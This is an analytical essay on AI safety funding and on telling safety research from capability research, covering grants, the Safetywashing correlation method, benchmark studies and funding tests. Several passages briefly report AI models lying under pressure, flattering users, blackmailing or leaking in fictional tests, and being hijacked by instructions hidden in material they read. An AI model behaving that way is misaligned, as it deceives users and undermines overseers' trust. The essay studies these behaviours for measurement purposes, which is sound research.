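| Stanford University, 2024 | $2,937,000 | Test agents' skill at cyberattacks | Only in the 2023 call |
| Center for Open Science, 2024 | $1,700,000 | Test models on scientific research | Only in the 2023 call |
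| Algorithmic Research Group, 2024 | $1,052,500 | Test how far agents can speed up AI research | Only in the 2023 call |
| Carnegie Mellon University, 2024 | $547,452 | Test agents on the office work of engineers, managers and accountants | Only in the 2023 call |
| Ought, 2023 | $358,000 | General support for a research assistant and work on supervising AI reasoning | No |
| AI Futures Project, 2024 | $505,000 | General support | No |
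| Resolution, 2026 | Up to $160 million | Speed up alignment research, partly through automation | No, but Resolution rules out large training runs |

These eight are not a representative sample, so the number of acknowledgements is weak evidence about funders in general. Short entries can also be very misleading. Someone who read only the entries for the five grants from the 2023 call would conclude that Open Philanthropy had ignored the danger of acceleration, when it had surveyed 47 people about it.

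When the record of an older grant doesn't explain how the research would improve safety, the funder may never have worked out an explanation. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Cotra said that most of the foundation's technical safety grants between 2015 and 2022 were based on rules of thumb, such as whether a good researcher cared about AI safety. She wanted an account of how each line of research would help, but working one out takes months, and the foundation would probably still end up funding a range of approaches. She made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and FTX's foundation could no longer pay what it had promised.

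Cotra also explained why funders have become less open. Open Philanthropy once hoped to publish even its reasons for rejecting applicants. But as AI became a large industry, the foundation gained opponents who searched its publications for anything embarrassing, and many other projects would suffer if it lost its standing. A funder that gives no explanation may therefore never have thought about capability effects, may have thought about them and found them small, or may have preferred not to discuss them in public.

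### When the person who measures also builds

Graham Neubig led the project that received the Carnegie Mellon grant, and Karthik Narasimhan led a Princeton project that received $1,045,620 from the same call. Both also build AI agents. The writer who started the forum discussion pointed out that Neubig had co-founded a company whose main product was an agent that develops software by itself, and that Narasimhan described his goal as building intelligent agents.

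Open Philanthropy had expected some overlap. At a webinar for applicants, one of its staff said that a team might have to build a capable agent to show what existing models could do, but that most of the effort should go into measurement. In the forum discussion, a commenter named Owen thought it could be right to fund the useful part of a researcher's work even if another part was harmful. He considered benchmarks fairly safe to fund because a funder can judge their quality. He expected developers mostly to use a new benchmark as a target in place of others just as good, while the public might learn something new from it. But he suspected that many such projects disappoint, and he was mildly sceptical of the grants overall.

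His argument about substitution is sensible when developers already have plenty of targets, but weaker when a benchmark introduces a kind of task that nobody has trained on. Neubig later co-developed SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks modelled on SWE-bench, which Narasimhan had helped to create. This shows how closely measuring agents and training them are linked, though it doesn't mean that the safety grants paid for SWE-Gym. A grant that covers only the measuring still supports a laboratory that does both.

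Safety and capability work also overlap in forecasting. Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $100,000 for a language-model project with Jacob Steinhardt's lab, and researchers at the lab have built their own AI forecaster.

### What a one-line purpose leaves out

Two safety funders gave money to the research group Ought but described it differently. Open Philanthropy justified its $1,593,333 grant in *Ought — General Support (2020)* by saying that Ought's research on factored cognition was relevant to alignment. Factored cognition means splitting a hard question into small parts for people or machines to answer separately. By 2023, the Future of Life Institute was describing Ought as a "product-driven" laboratory building Elicit, a research assistant based on language models. The institute also gave a safety reason, saying that supervising each step of an AI's reasoning,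 instead of only its result, might avoid some alignment failures.

That is a good reason to support research on supervision. Elicit itself helps people search and summarise scientific papers, which is as useful to a capabilities researcher as to a safety researcher. In September 2023 it became a separate company with $9 million from investors. General support funds whatever an organisation goes on to do, so a grant's stated purpose may be accurate when the grant is made but describe only part of what the money eventually funds.

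The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for the investor Jaan Tallinn and others, publishes the amounts it recommends but not the reasons for them. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains that the amounts come from estimates by the funder and a group of recommenders of how much good an extra dollar would do at each organisation. In the 2024 round, the fund's "freedom" panel recommended $352,000 for the AI Futures Project, its main panel $71,000 and its "fairness" panel nothing. These figures show that the panels disagreed, but not whether anyone lowered an estimate because a project might speed up AI, since any such reduction isn't listed separately from the total.

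Resolution has supplied most of the explanation for its grant from Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive called it the funder's biggest for technical AI safety so far, according to Pirate Wires (2026). The grant is $108 million, with another $52 million depending on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. Resolution wants to do theoretical alignment research with AI at closer to the speed of the large companies. Its promise to avoid large training runs removes the most obvious way to advance the frontier, but does not cover better methods for organising AI researchers, which Anthropic's experiments suggest could also be useful for capability research. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, which is quick for such a sum, though Resolution was arguing for speed.

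Companies also pay for outside safety research. OpenAI promised $7.5 million in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* to The Alignment Project, a fund led by Britain's AI Security Institute, for work on reducing the risks of misaligned AI. That purpose is fairly clear, but it doesn't determine what any particular recipient will do.

A grant description written in advance cannot show what the recipient would have done without the money. A university laboratory that gets a grant for a benchmark may have been unable to afford the work otherwise, or it may have planned the benchmark anyway, in which case the grant frees other money for building agents. Funders could get some evidence by asking unsuccessful applicants a year later what happened to their projects. If most went ahead with other money, the grants probably changed less than their stated purposes suggest.

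### Buying shares for the sake of safety

Open Philanthropy stressed in 2017 that it owned no part of OpenAI. In 2021, Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, and Moskovitz joined it. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes part of a New York Times article from the day in November when Anthropic's shares began trading. In the article, Moskovitz said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors were moving too fast and should slow down.

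The company can spend money from such a round on anything it wants, much like a general support grant. Moskovitz also became a board observer, who attends meetings but has no vote, so he had less formal power than Karnofsky had at OpenAI. His statement suggests that his influence did not keep Anthropic out of the race. Anthropic might have raced harder with other investors, but he offered no example of a decision that he or Tallinn had changed.

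People who worry about AI have another reason to own such shares: they gain value if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work is likely to need the most money. In the *80,000 Hours* interview, Cotra agreed that a funder could prepare for a jump in the price of computing power by investing in chip makers such as Nvidia. This is a reasonable hedge, but it does not require financing an AI company. Shares bought from another investor offer similar protection without giving the developer new money.

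Safety budgets are now closely tied to the AI industry's profits. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the next wave of safety money depended on stock-market listings by AI companies, and Resolution hopes for donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people made rich by Anthropic. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth also depends on AI. A commenter on his draft thought this might be fine, because safety money would matter less if AI stalled. That would be true if the danger fell along with share prices, but not if a crash left powerful models in use while the groups that test them ran out of money.

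A funder with a large stake also loses money if governments restrict AI, so it has a reason to favour safety work that leaves companies free to grow. Moskovitz's public call for a slowdown is evidence against this motive in his case. He and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 to avoid profiting personally, though the nonprofit can still give away more if the shares rise. The couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot check whether it also pays groups that are supposed to judge Anthropic or its rivals.

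## Can statistics separate safety benchmarks from capability benchmarks?

Funders could rely less on an applicant's stated purpose if a calculation showed whether a test measures safety or general capability. Richard Ren and colleagues proposed one in *Safetywashing*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. They examined benchmarks that researchers and companies already used to report safety progress. If such a benchmark ranks models in nearly the same order as tests of knowledge and reasoning do, a company can raise its safety score just by building a stronger model.

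### How the calculation works

Ren and colleagues gathered scores for 27 base models, which have had only pretraining, and 26 chat models, which have been trained further to follow instructions. They analysed the two groups separately. They measured capability with twelve benchmarks, covering areas such as school mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense.

The scores form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Benchmarks use different scales, so the researchers standardised each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This sum, the first principal component, gives model i its capability score,

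sᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂,

where zᵢⱼ is the model's standardised score on benchmark j, and the squares of the weights w add up to 1. The score captured 78.3% of the variation among base models and 70.8% among chat models. A model that did well on one of the twelve benchmarks usually did well on the others.

The last step compares the capability score with a safety benchmark, after reversing any scale on which a high number means danger. Ren and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. If no two models tie, it is

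ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's rank in capability and its rank in safety. The result is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues call it the capabilities correlation and write it as a percentage.

Here is the calculation for five invented models, with two capability benchmarks instead of twelve.

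| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 5 | −1.93 | 35 | 60 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 20 | −0.73 | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| C | 50 | 15 | −0.47 | 45 | 80 | 50 |
| D | 60 | 40 | 1.20 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| E | 70 | 45 | 1.93 | 75 | 70 | 40 |
| Correlation with capability | | | | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.8 |

The analysis gives the two benchmarks equal weight because there are only two and they broadly agree. Model A's standardised scores are −1.41 and −1.32, so its capability score is (−1.41 − 1.32)/√2 = −1.93. The models rank in the same order on the truthfulness test as on capability, except that B and C are swapped. The squared rank differences therefore add up to 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

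A company that replaced model A with model E could announce that truthfulness had more than doubled, even if it had done nothing specifically to improve it. It could not make the same claim about flattery, where E is the worst of the five models.

### What the chat models' scores showed

Ren and colleagues used the 81.5% correlation between SAT and ACT mathematics scores as a standard for a high correlation. The two American university entrance exams test much the same thing. The twelve capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The researchers treated any correlation below 40% as low.

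| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability (chat models) |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Solving language puzzles that fooled older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in a conversation | 78.7% |
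| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated highly with general capabilities. On the ethics tests, stronger models were better at recognising moral considerations, but they flattered users more and did worse on MACHIAVELLI. This fits the distinction between intellectual and moral virtues that Hendrycks and Mazeika borrowed. Ren and colleagues suspect that scores on tests of moral knowledge generally rise with capability while scores on tests of behaviour may not, but they warn against relying on this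 rule without measuring the correlation.

Most of the bias tests had low correlations with capability. One exception was a version of BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, in which each passage contains the answer to the question. BBQ's creators included this version only for comparison with questions that the passage leaves open. Its correlation with capability was 76.8%, but Google DeepMind still reported it as a safety result for its Gemma models. Ren and colleagues concluded that instructions for using a benchmark do little to prevent its misuse, so the benchmark itself should be designed to remove the effect of capability as far as possible.

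### Benchmarks for scalable oversight

GPQA and QuALITY are used in research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI whose work people cannot fully check. GPQA's writers wanted science questions too hard for non-experts to answer with a search engine, so that researchers could test ways of getting reliable answers from an AI that knows more than its supervisor. Ren and colleagues classify both as capability benchmarks because of the high correlations. They add that many methods developed with such questions are repackaged ways of making models better at answering them.

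That criticism is fair when a team's only evidence is that its model now gets more GPQA questions right. It is less fair to the experiments GPQA was designed for, in which a researcher can keep the AI the same and compare how often a non-expert reaches the right answer under different procedures, such as reading a debate between two copies of the AI. Scores from 26 models working alone contain no information about that comparison.

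Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to such careful designs. For example, early work on how well image classifiers work on blurred or noisy pictures used measures that corrected for general accuracy, but later work moved away from them. This concern applies to how people report results on GPQA, but it is no reason to count a well-controlled oversight experiment as capability research.

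### Attacks and weapons knowledge

Some of the clearest contrasts were between tests of whether a model withstands attack. AdvGLUE takes ordinary language questions and adds typos, paraphrases and other changes meant to confuse a model. Its correlation with capability was 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the same kinds of question without the changes, so the changes did not make the test noticeably more distinct from capability benchmarks. For the three sets of jailbreaks, the correlations were between −28.4% and −42.8%.

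Image models showed a similar contrast. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models often misclassify, had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy. For resistance to adversarial attacks, which an algorithm computes against the model, the correlation was −41.8%. People can give much the same reasons for calling either kind of test distinct from capability, so Ren and colleagues take the difference in correlations as evidence that such arguments are a poor guide to which tests are distinct.

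Most of the findings change little for base models, but the jailbreak results change a lot, with correlations for the same three sets between −61.5% and −79.2%. Base models aren't trained to refuse, so a stronger one probably gives more competent harmful answers. Chat training appears to weaken this link. The correlation therefore depends on how the models were trained as well as on the benchmark.

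WMDP consists of questions whose answers could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and a model scores higher by getting them wrong. Its scores' correlations with general capability ranged from −81.1% to −87.5%. Ren and colleagues say that benchmarks like this are not prone to safetywashing, because a company cannot improve its score by building a stronger model. But WMDP scores correlate with general capability about as strongly as ETHICS scores do, but negatively, so a company can look safe on WMDP by releasing a weak model. The benchmark is more useful for checking whether a method has removed dangerous knowledge from a model and left the rest intact.

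### Why the Brier score follows accuracy

Two measures of calibration gave very different results. Ren and colleagues compared each with accuracy on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, rather than with the capability score. Among chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for calibration error, with both measures reversed so that higher is better.

The reason is that the Brier score is the sum of two quantities. Let c be the confidence a model states in an answer, and a(c) the share of answers at that confidence that are right. Then

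Brier score = average of (a(c) − c)² + average of a(c)(1 − a(c)).

The first term is the squared calibration error, and the second is refinement. Refinement shrinks as the model gets more answers right, and it does not measure how closely the stated confidence matches the results. The overconfident forecaster in the earlier example had a Brier score of 0.25, with 0.04 from miscalibration and 0.21 from refinement, and recalibration removed only the 0.04.

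The refinement term usually varies much more than the calibration term across models of different strength. Suppose a weak model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. A strong model that is right 95% of the time but states 85% confidence has a calibration error of ten percentage points, which adds only 0.01 to its Brier score. Its total score is about 0.06, far better than the weak model's despite its worse calibration.

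Someone comparing two calibration techniques on one model can still use the Brier score, because the model's accuracy will hardly change. Across models, calibration error is the better measure, but it isn't always independent of accuracy. Its correlation was 47.9% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, above the researchers' limit for a low correlation. On MMLU it fell to −8.2% after they rescaled each model's confidence with a single adjustable number.

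### From a set of models to a safety method

A correlation across models does not show what a training method does to one model. Suppose a new method raises model C's truthfulness score from 45 to 70 and leaves its knowledge and mathematics scores unchanged. That is differential safety progress, even though the truthfulness test has a 0.9 correlation with capability across models. A method could also raise a model's score on a low-correlation benchmark by making the model more capable. Much better evidence about a method comes from measuring the same model's safety and general abilities before and after training, as researchers did in Anthropic's experiment with ten alignment failures.

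Commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post by adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), shash42 pointed out another problem. More capable models tend to be newer, so their developers may have had better safety techniques. A safety benchmark could therefore correlate strongly with capabilities because safety research had succeeded. Researchers could also lower the correlation by adding weak models with a lot of safety training to the sample, which matters if money or publication depends on it.

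The co-author who posts as adamk agreed that the correlations are not causal and may not hold for stronger models or new training methods. He also hoped that researchers would find training methods that make every safety property improve with capability. If they did, every safety benchmark would correlate highly with capability, and the correlations alone would not show whether safety had improved or the benchmarks had never measured it.

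A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, as Ren and colleagues say. Random scores would also have a low correlation. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a more realistic example from R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. One possible measure is specificity, the share of harmless records that the model calls harmless. It correlated with MMLU at only 0.16, but a model that called every record harmless would get a perfect score.

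R-Judge's official measure, F1, had a correlation of 0.76 and the opposite flaw. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always raises the alarm scores 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so that model would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models. Ren's method would lead to opposite conclusions about the two measures, even though a model could do well on either without telling safe records from unsafe ones.

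In the forum post, adamk and colleagues conclude from high correlations that safety researchers should work on problems that stay the same or get worse as models get stronger. They expect companies to reduce the other problems anyway. Researchers may have little computing power for safety work if AI starts to speed up its own development, and adamk and colleagues do not want them to use it to make models more intelligent and call that safety.

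This is sensible advice about priorities, but a property that improves with scale may still matter. The improvement can be too slow. If a stronger model makes harmful mistakes half as often but people use it ten times as much, the number of harmful mistakes grows fivefold. Trends can also change. Larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA because they had learned more misconceptions, but later, larger models scored better. The post suggests that sycophancy may reverse in the same way.

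The size of the improvement matters as well. *Safetywashing* describes a benchmark as open to misuse if it has both a high correlation and a high slope, meaning that its score rises steeply with capability. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, found this confusing. For an ordinary correlation r,

slope = r × (spread of safety scores) / (spread of capability scores),

and the capability scores are the same for every benchmark. Once the correlation is known, the slope therefore adds only how widely the safety scores vary. The commenter suggested reporting that spread directly, or using the slope alone, since a company can exploit a measure only if it rises a lot with capability.

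If five models score 50.1, 50.2, 50.3, 50.4 and 50.5 in order of capability, the correlation is perfect, but nobody could advertise the strongest model as a great advance in safety, and a method that added ten points would stand out. The co-author agreed that this was a more natural way to put it. Scores on MACHIAVELLI also varied little from model to model, so its correlation of −49.9% is weak evidence that stronger models behave much more ruthlessly.

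### Newer models and larger samples

These percentages come from old models. The chat models included Llama 2, Falcon and Qwen1.5. Ren and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o separately, and it was clearly more capable than all of them. Later studies support the general finding that many safety benchmarks follow capability, but they give reason to distrust the exact figures.

The broadest of these studies, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests in their own category, though more capable models scored worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The main findings held for models from before October 2024 and for later ones.

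BBQ was again a problem because its accuracy score was closer to tests of reasoning than to other tests of bias. One question mentions a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might pick the man because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and the accuracy score does not distinguish the two. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

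They also found that tests in which another AI grades free-form answers resembled one another more than tests of the same property did. Some of what looks like a common safety or capability factor may therefore come from the tests' format rather than their subject.

The benchmarks that have low correlations with capability don't all measure a single quality called safety, either. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses Ren's data to compare benchmarks that had passed the capability test. Apart from the three sets of jailbreaks, many of them correlated very weakly with one another, so a high score on one is poor evidence of a high score on another.

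The correlations are also unstable in small samples. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a strong trade-off (a correlation of −0.64) between R-Judge's specificity and AgentHarm, a test of whether agents refuse to carry out harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws produced a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. My invented example has only five models, so it would prove nothing even if they were real.

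Even with 26 models, chance can change a measured correlation considerably. By a standard approximation, an observed correlation of 0.33 among 26 independent models is compatible with a true value from about −0.06 to 0.64. Ren's figures are even more uncertain, because eight of the 26 chat models belonged to the Qwen1.5 family and were not independent.

Wang and colleagues saw a similar change when they tested whether models avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Stronger models tended to do worse among the first 21 tested (correlation −0.44), but the correlation was much weaker among 40 models (−0.16), and chance could explain the difference. Among models from the same developer, the correlation averaged close to zero. Models from different developers often differed in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar.

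Two other studies found weak links between capability and behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between a model's safety and its rating on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), people tried to hijack agents by hiding instructions in material the agents would read. Attacks succeeded slightly less often against models with higher GPQA scores, but the correlation of −0.31 could easily be due to chance. Within Anthropic's Claude family, the more capable models resisted attacks better. The researchers concluded that a model's family and training mattered more than its capability.

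The choice of models can also raise correlations. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. The chat models in Ren's study ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters. The same benchmarks might correlate less with capability among rival models of similar strength, which are the ones a customer or regulator usually has to compare.

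A single capability score still describes newer models fairly well. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, slightly below the 0.79 within a category. But Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a possible second component, which combines skill at agentic tasks with weakness in vision and perhaps mathematics. Ren's twelve benchmarks included no agentic tasks, so a safety test that depended on agentic skill could correlate weakly with Ren's score and still measure a capability.

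### Separating safety from skill by design

Some researchers have tried to remove the effect of capability when they build a test, instead of looking for it afterwards. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed *The MASK Benchmark* to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They give a model a reason to say something false, for example by asking it to write a press statement for an organisation that would benefit from a false claim. Then they ask it neutral questions about the same claim to find out what it consistently treats as true. They count the model as lying if its statement contradicts those answers, whether or not the answers are correct.

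Among 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a correlation of 87.3%), but honesty fell (−59.9%). The test therefore separates accuracy from honesty, which TruthfulQA mixes together. The scoring may explain part of the fall in honesty, because a model with no consistent belief about a claim cannot lie about it under the test's definition. A weak model can therefore look honest because it is ignorant.

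*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) examines a similar problem in agents that operate a phone. An agent that gets lost in a menu does no harm, but it has not made a safe choice. The researchers therefore counted safe choices only when the agent produced an action relevant to the risk. Across eight models, general skill correlated strongly with producing such an action (0.906) but weakly with choosing safely (0.239). Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 completed almost the same share of ordinary tasks, 53.0% and 52.8%, but when they acted at a risky moment, Claude chose safely 88.0% of the time and MobileAgent 31.4%.

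## What tests can sort a project before it is funded or published?

Safety researchers have proposed several tests for deciding whether to fund a particular project or publish its results. A benchmark's correlation with capability isn't enough to make either decision. The proposed tests involve comparing a method with the trend among ordinary models, judging whether somebody else would soon have done the same work, examining what the researcher was trying to achieve, or weighing the project against the sizes of the safety and capabilities fields.

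### The trendline test

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside illustrated the trendline test in 2022 with anomaly detectors, which should flag images unlike those in a model's training data. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a detector rates a random unusual image as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing scores 50%. Hendrycks and Woodside plotted this score against accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. More accurate models were generally better at spotting anomalies, so a researcher could report progress in safety just by training a better classifier. But the trendline reached only about 88% AUROC at perfect accuracy, so to get further, researchers had to improve anomaly detection among models with the same accuracy.

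A method's surplus over the trend is

surplus = s − (a + bc),

where s is its safety score, c is its capability score and a + bc is the safety score that the trend predicts. In the table, the trend is 38 + 0.5c, which also reaches 88 at perfect accuracy. The other figures are invented.

| Model | Accuracy | Predicted AUROC | Actual AUROC | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76 | 76 | 76 | 0 |
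| Same classifier, new detector | 76 | 76 | 82 | 6 |
| Better classifier, old detector | 88 | 82 | 82 | 0 |
| Better classifier, new detector | 88 | 82 | 88 | 6 |

The new detector and the better classifier each raise the safety score to 82, but only the detector beats the trend. The model with both beats the trend by the same amount as the detector alone and is also 12 points more accurate. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* would count the combined model as improving the balance between safety and capabilities. It would not meet the stricter standard that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend to cautious researchers, which is to leave general capabilities roughly unchanged.

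The test depends on what counts as a general capability. One critic objected that unreliability is a major obstacle to selling AI, so making models more robust or honest speeds up the industry even if their accuracy stays the same. A defender of the test replied that commercial value differs from general capability. For instance, making image classifiers resistant to adversarial attack lowers their ordinary accuracy. The defender also knew of no leading model that interpretability research had made more accurate. Another commenter expected that to change, and pointed to a new language-model architecture as an early sign.

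If that commenter is right, the test misses an important kind of harm. It measures what a method does to the models in an experiment, but a safety paper can also give other researchers an idea that raises capabilities years later. The test also requires results, which a funder reading a proposal does not have. At best, the funder can pay for a small pilot and measure both scores before paying for the rest.

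### X-risk sheets

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika also introduced the x-risk sheet, a questionnaire for papers that claim to reduce existential risk. Researchers explain how their work would reduce the risk and name one way it might speed up general capabilities. Hendrycks and his colleagues began including completed sheets in their own papers.

A commenter on LessWrong was reminded of the safety forms that psychology students fill in before running a study. In the commenter's experience, students ran the study they wanted and adjusted their answers just before the deadline. The commenter cited a sheet, attached to a paper on AI forecasting, that argued better forecasts would help political leaders cope with the turbulence AI might cause. Almost any AI paper can be said to help in such a general way. The commenter feared that regular use of the sheets would increase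 safetywashing, because researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to say something.

Someone who worked for Hendrycks agreed that people would exploit the questionnaire, but thought they could exploit vague conversations and personal connections more easily. Without the questionnaire, the forecasting researchers could still have told funders that their paper was about safety, and critics would have had no written argument to challenge. The same person would have worried about a rule that covered every paper at a conference, but not about one limited to papers that claim to be about safety or researchers who want safety funding.

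The narrower rule seems better, though one of Hendrycks and Mazeika's principles makes the sheets easy to complete. They argue that researchers should not have to trace a direct path from their work to a particular failure, because accidents in complex systems also have indirect causes, such as a poor safety culture or pressure to work fast. This is standard in safety engineering, but almost any paper can claim to improve a field's culture. Funders could ask for a prediction that might turn out wrong, such as which developers will use a method within two years. The first sheets are four years old, so somebody could already check how many of the expected benefits have appeared.

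### Would others have done it soon?

The counterfactual test estimates how long others would have taken to reach the same result. That delay can differ between the safety and capability parts of one project. Suppose a new training method makes models both more capable and easier to supervise. If others were three months from the same capability gain but three years from solving the supervision problem, the method probably does more good than its raw effect on capabilities suggests.

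One writer on LessWrong thinks that other people would have made most capability advances anyway, while most safety advances depend on the few people who work on them. By this reasoning, a project could add more to capabilities than to safety and still be worth doing. The writer also fears that researchers who try to avoid advancing capabilities at all would do harmless but useless work.

The discount also applies to safety research. *When is AI safety research harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that highly theoretical safety research probably would not happen otherwise, while empirical safety research has a smaller counterfactual effect. For example, companies need models that follow instructions, so they have their own reasons to fund some empirical work.

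Unlikely effects matter as well as likely ones. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk nonprofit, argues in *A note about differential technological development* (2022) that unusual research is less likely than mainstream research to bring advanced AI closer, but may bring it much closer if it does. With mainstream research, somebody else would probably have the same idea within months or a few years. A 1% chance of saving the field two years has about the same expected effect as definitely saving it one week. Soares advises both kinds of researcher to be careful about what they publish.

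The main problem with the counterfactual test is that the people who apply it usually want to do the work. Conjecture feared that "others will do it anyway" could excuse almost anything. A commenter on its post pointed out that this excuse can only make the harm smaller. It doesn't give anyone a positive reason to do capability work, so a researcher who relies on it still has to show a benefit to safety. A reader of Soares's post was more pessimistic, arguing that because most of the ways research might advance alignment have not happened yet, people can argue themselves into any conclusion and will tend to conclude that their own work is good.

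Independent discovery is the best evidence that a result would have been found soon anyway. Calif and OpenAI reported the cause of the PHP flaw on the same day, so neither can have sped up its discovery by much. But this evidence usually comes after a project is finished, and a secretive rival may never disclose what it found.

### On purpose or as a by-product

Soares has also proposed a simpler rule, asking people to stop deliberately and directly advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. His request did not cover alignment researchers whose work sometimes advances capabilities as a by-product, although he thought some of them accepted side effects that he would not.

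A researcher can follow this rule without guessing what rivals will do. It separates the decision to train a model as large as GPT-3 from the development of RLHF, much as the commenter on Altman's interview did. But a reader doubted that it would change anyone's behaviour, because capability researchers who care about safety can describe their own work as a regrettable side effect. Another replied that many people openly consider faster AI a benefit, so the request does apply to some people. Soares himself expected some people to rationalise capability research as alignment research.

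A bigger weakness is that purpose is a poor guide to how much a project will advance capabilities. A small team that tries to advance the frontier may achieve nothing, while a safety team may accidentally find a technique that every company adopts. Purpose is also hard for outsiders to verify, though they can look at which score a team was trying to raise. In Anthropic's experiment with ten alignment failures, the agents had to raise safety scores, whereas FiveThirtyNine's makers judged it by the accuracy of its forecasts. A grant application that names the score the team will use to judge success is better evidence of purpose than a statement of concern about AI risk.

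### How large is the project beside each field?

The defender of the Anthropic Fellows programme estimated that the world invests about 30 times as much in AI capabilities as in safety. This suggests comparing a project's contribution to each field with the field's total. Let s and c be what the project adds to safety and capabilities in a year, and S and C what everyone adds. The project passes the relative-scale test if

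s/S > c/C.

If progress is proportional to investment, C is 30 times S. If a year's safety progress is 100 units, a year's capability progress is 3,000. A project that adds 1 unit to safety and 5 to capabilities increases safety progress by 1% and capability progress by 0.17%. It would pass even if it added 29 units to capabilities.

The ratio of 30 is a guess. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, Tom Barnes of Founders Pledge, which advises donors, put it at 250 to 1. At that ratio, the same project would increase capability progress by 0.02%. Money is also a poor measure of progress. One commenter thought that 10% more capability researchers would speed up the field by only about 3%, because extra people get in each other's way and computing power matters too.

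Even with the right totals, a 1% gain in safety need not make up for a 1% gain in capabilities. A more careful estimate from a LessWrong discussion allows for this. It expresses the harm from capability side effects, as a fraction of the benefit from safety research, as

A × B × C,

where C now has a different meaning. A is the number of safety researchers divided by the number of all AI researchers, which the commenter put between 1% and 10%. B is how much they speed up capabilities compared with how much they would if they worked on them directly, perhaps 10%. C is how much worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month, perhaps 10 times. The harm is then 1% to 10% of the benefit.

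The commenter thought the real dispute was about B. Other people in the field seemed to believe that safety researchers speed up capabilities about as much as capability researchers do (B = 1), or ten times as much when they do good alignment work (B = 10). The harm rises to between 10% and 100% of the benefit if B is 1, and at least equals the benefit if B is 10.

### One discovery can reverse the answer

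All these calculations use averages, but a few discoveries may account for much of the effect. With the 30-to-1 ratio, the project that adds 1 unit to safety and 5 to capabilities passes. If it also has a 2% chance of producing a discovery worth a full year of the field's capability progress, or 3,000 units, its expected contribution to capabilities rises from 5 units to 65. That is 2.2% of the field's total, so the project fails. It fails whenever the chance of such a discovery exceeds about one in 120, and no funder can reliably tell a chance of one in 200 from one in 50.

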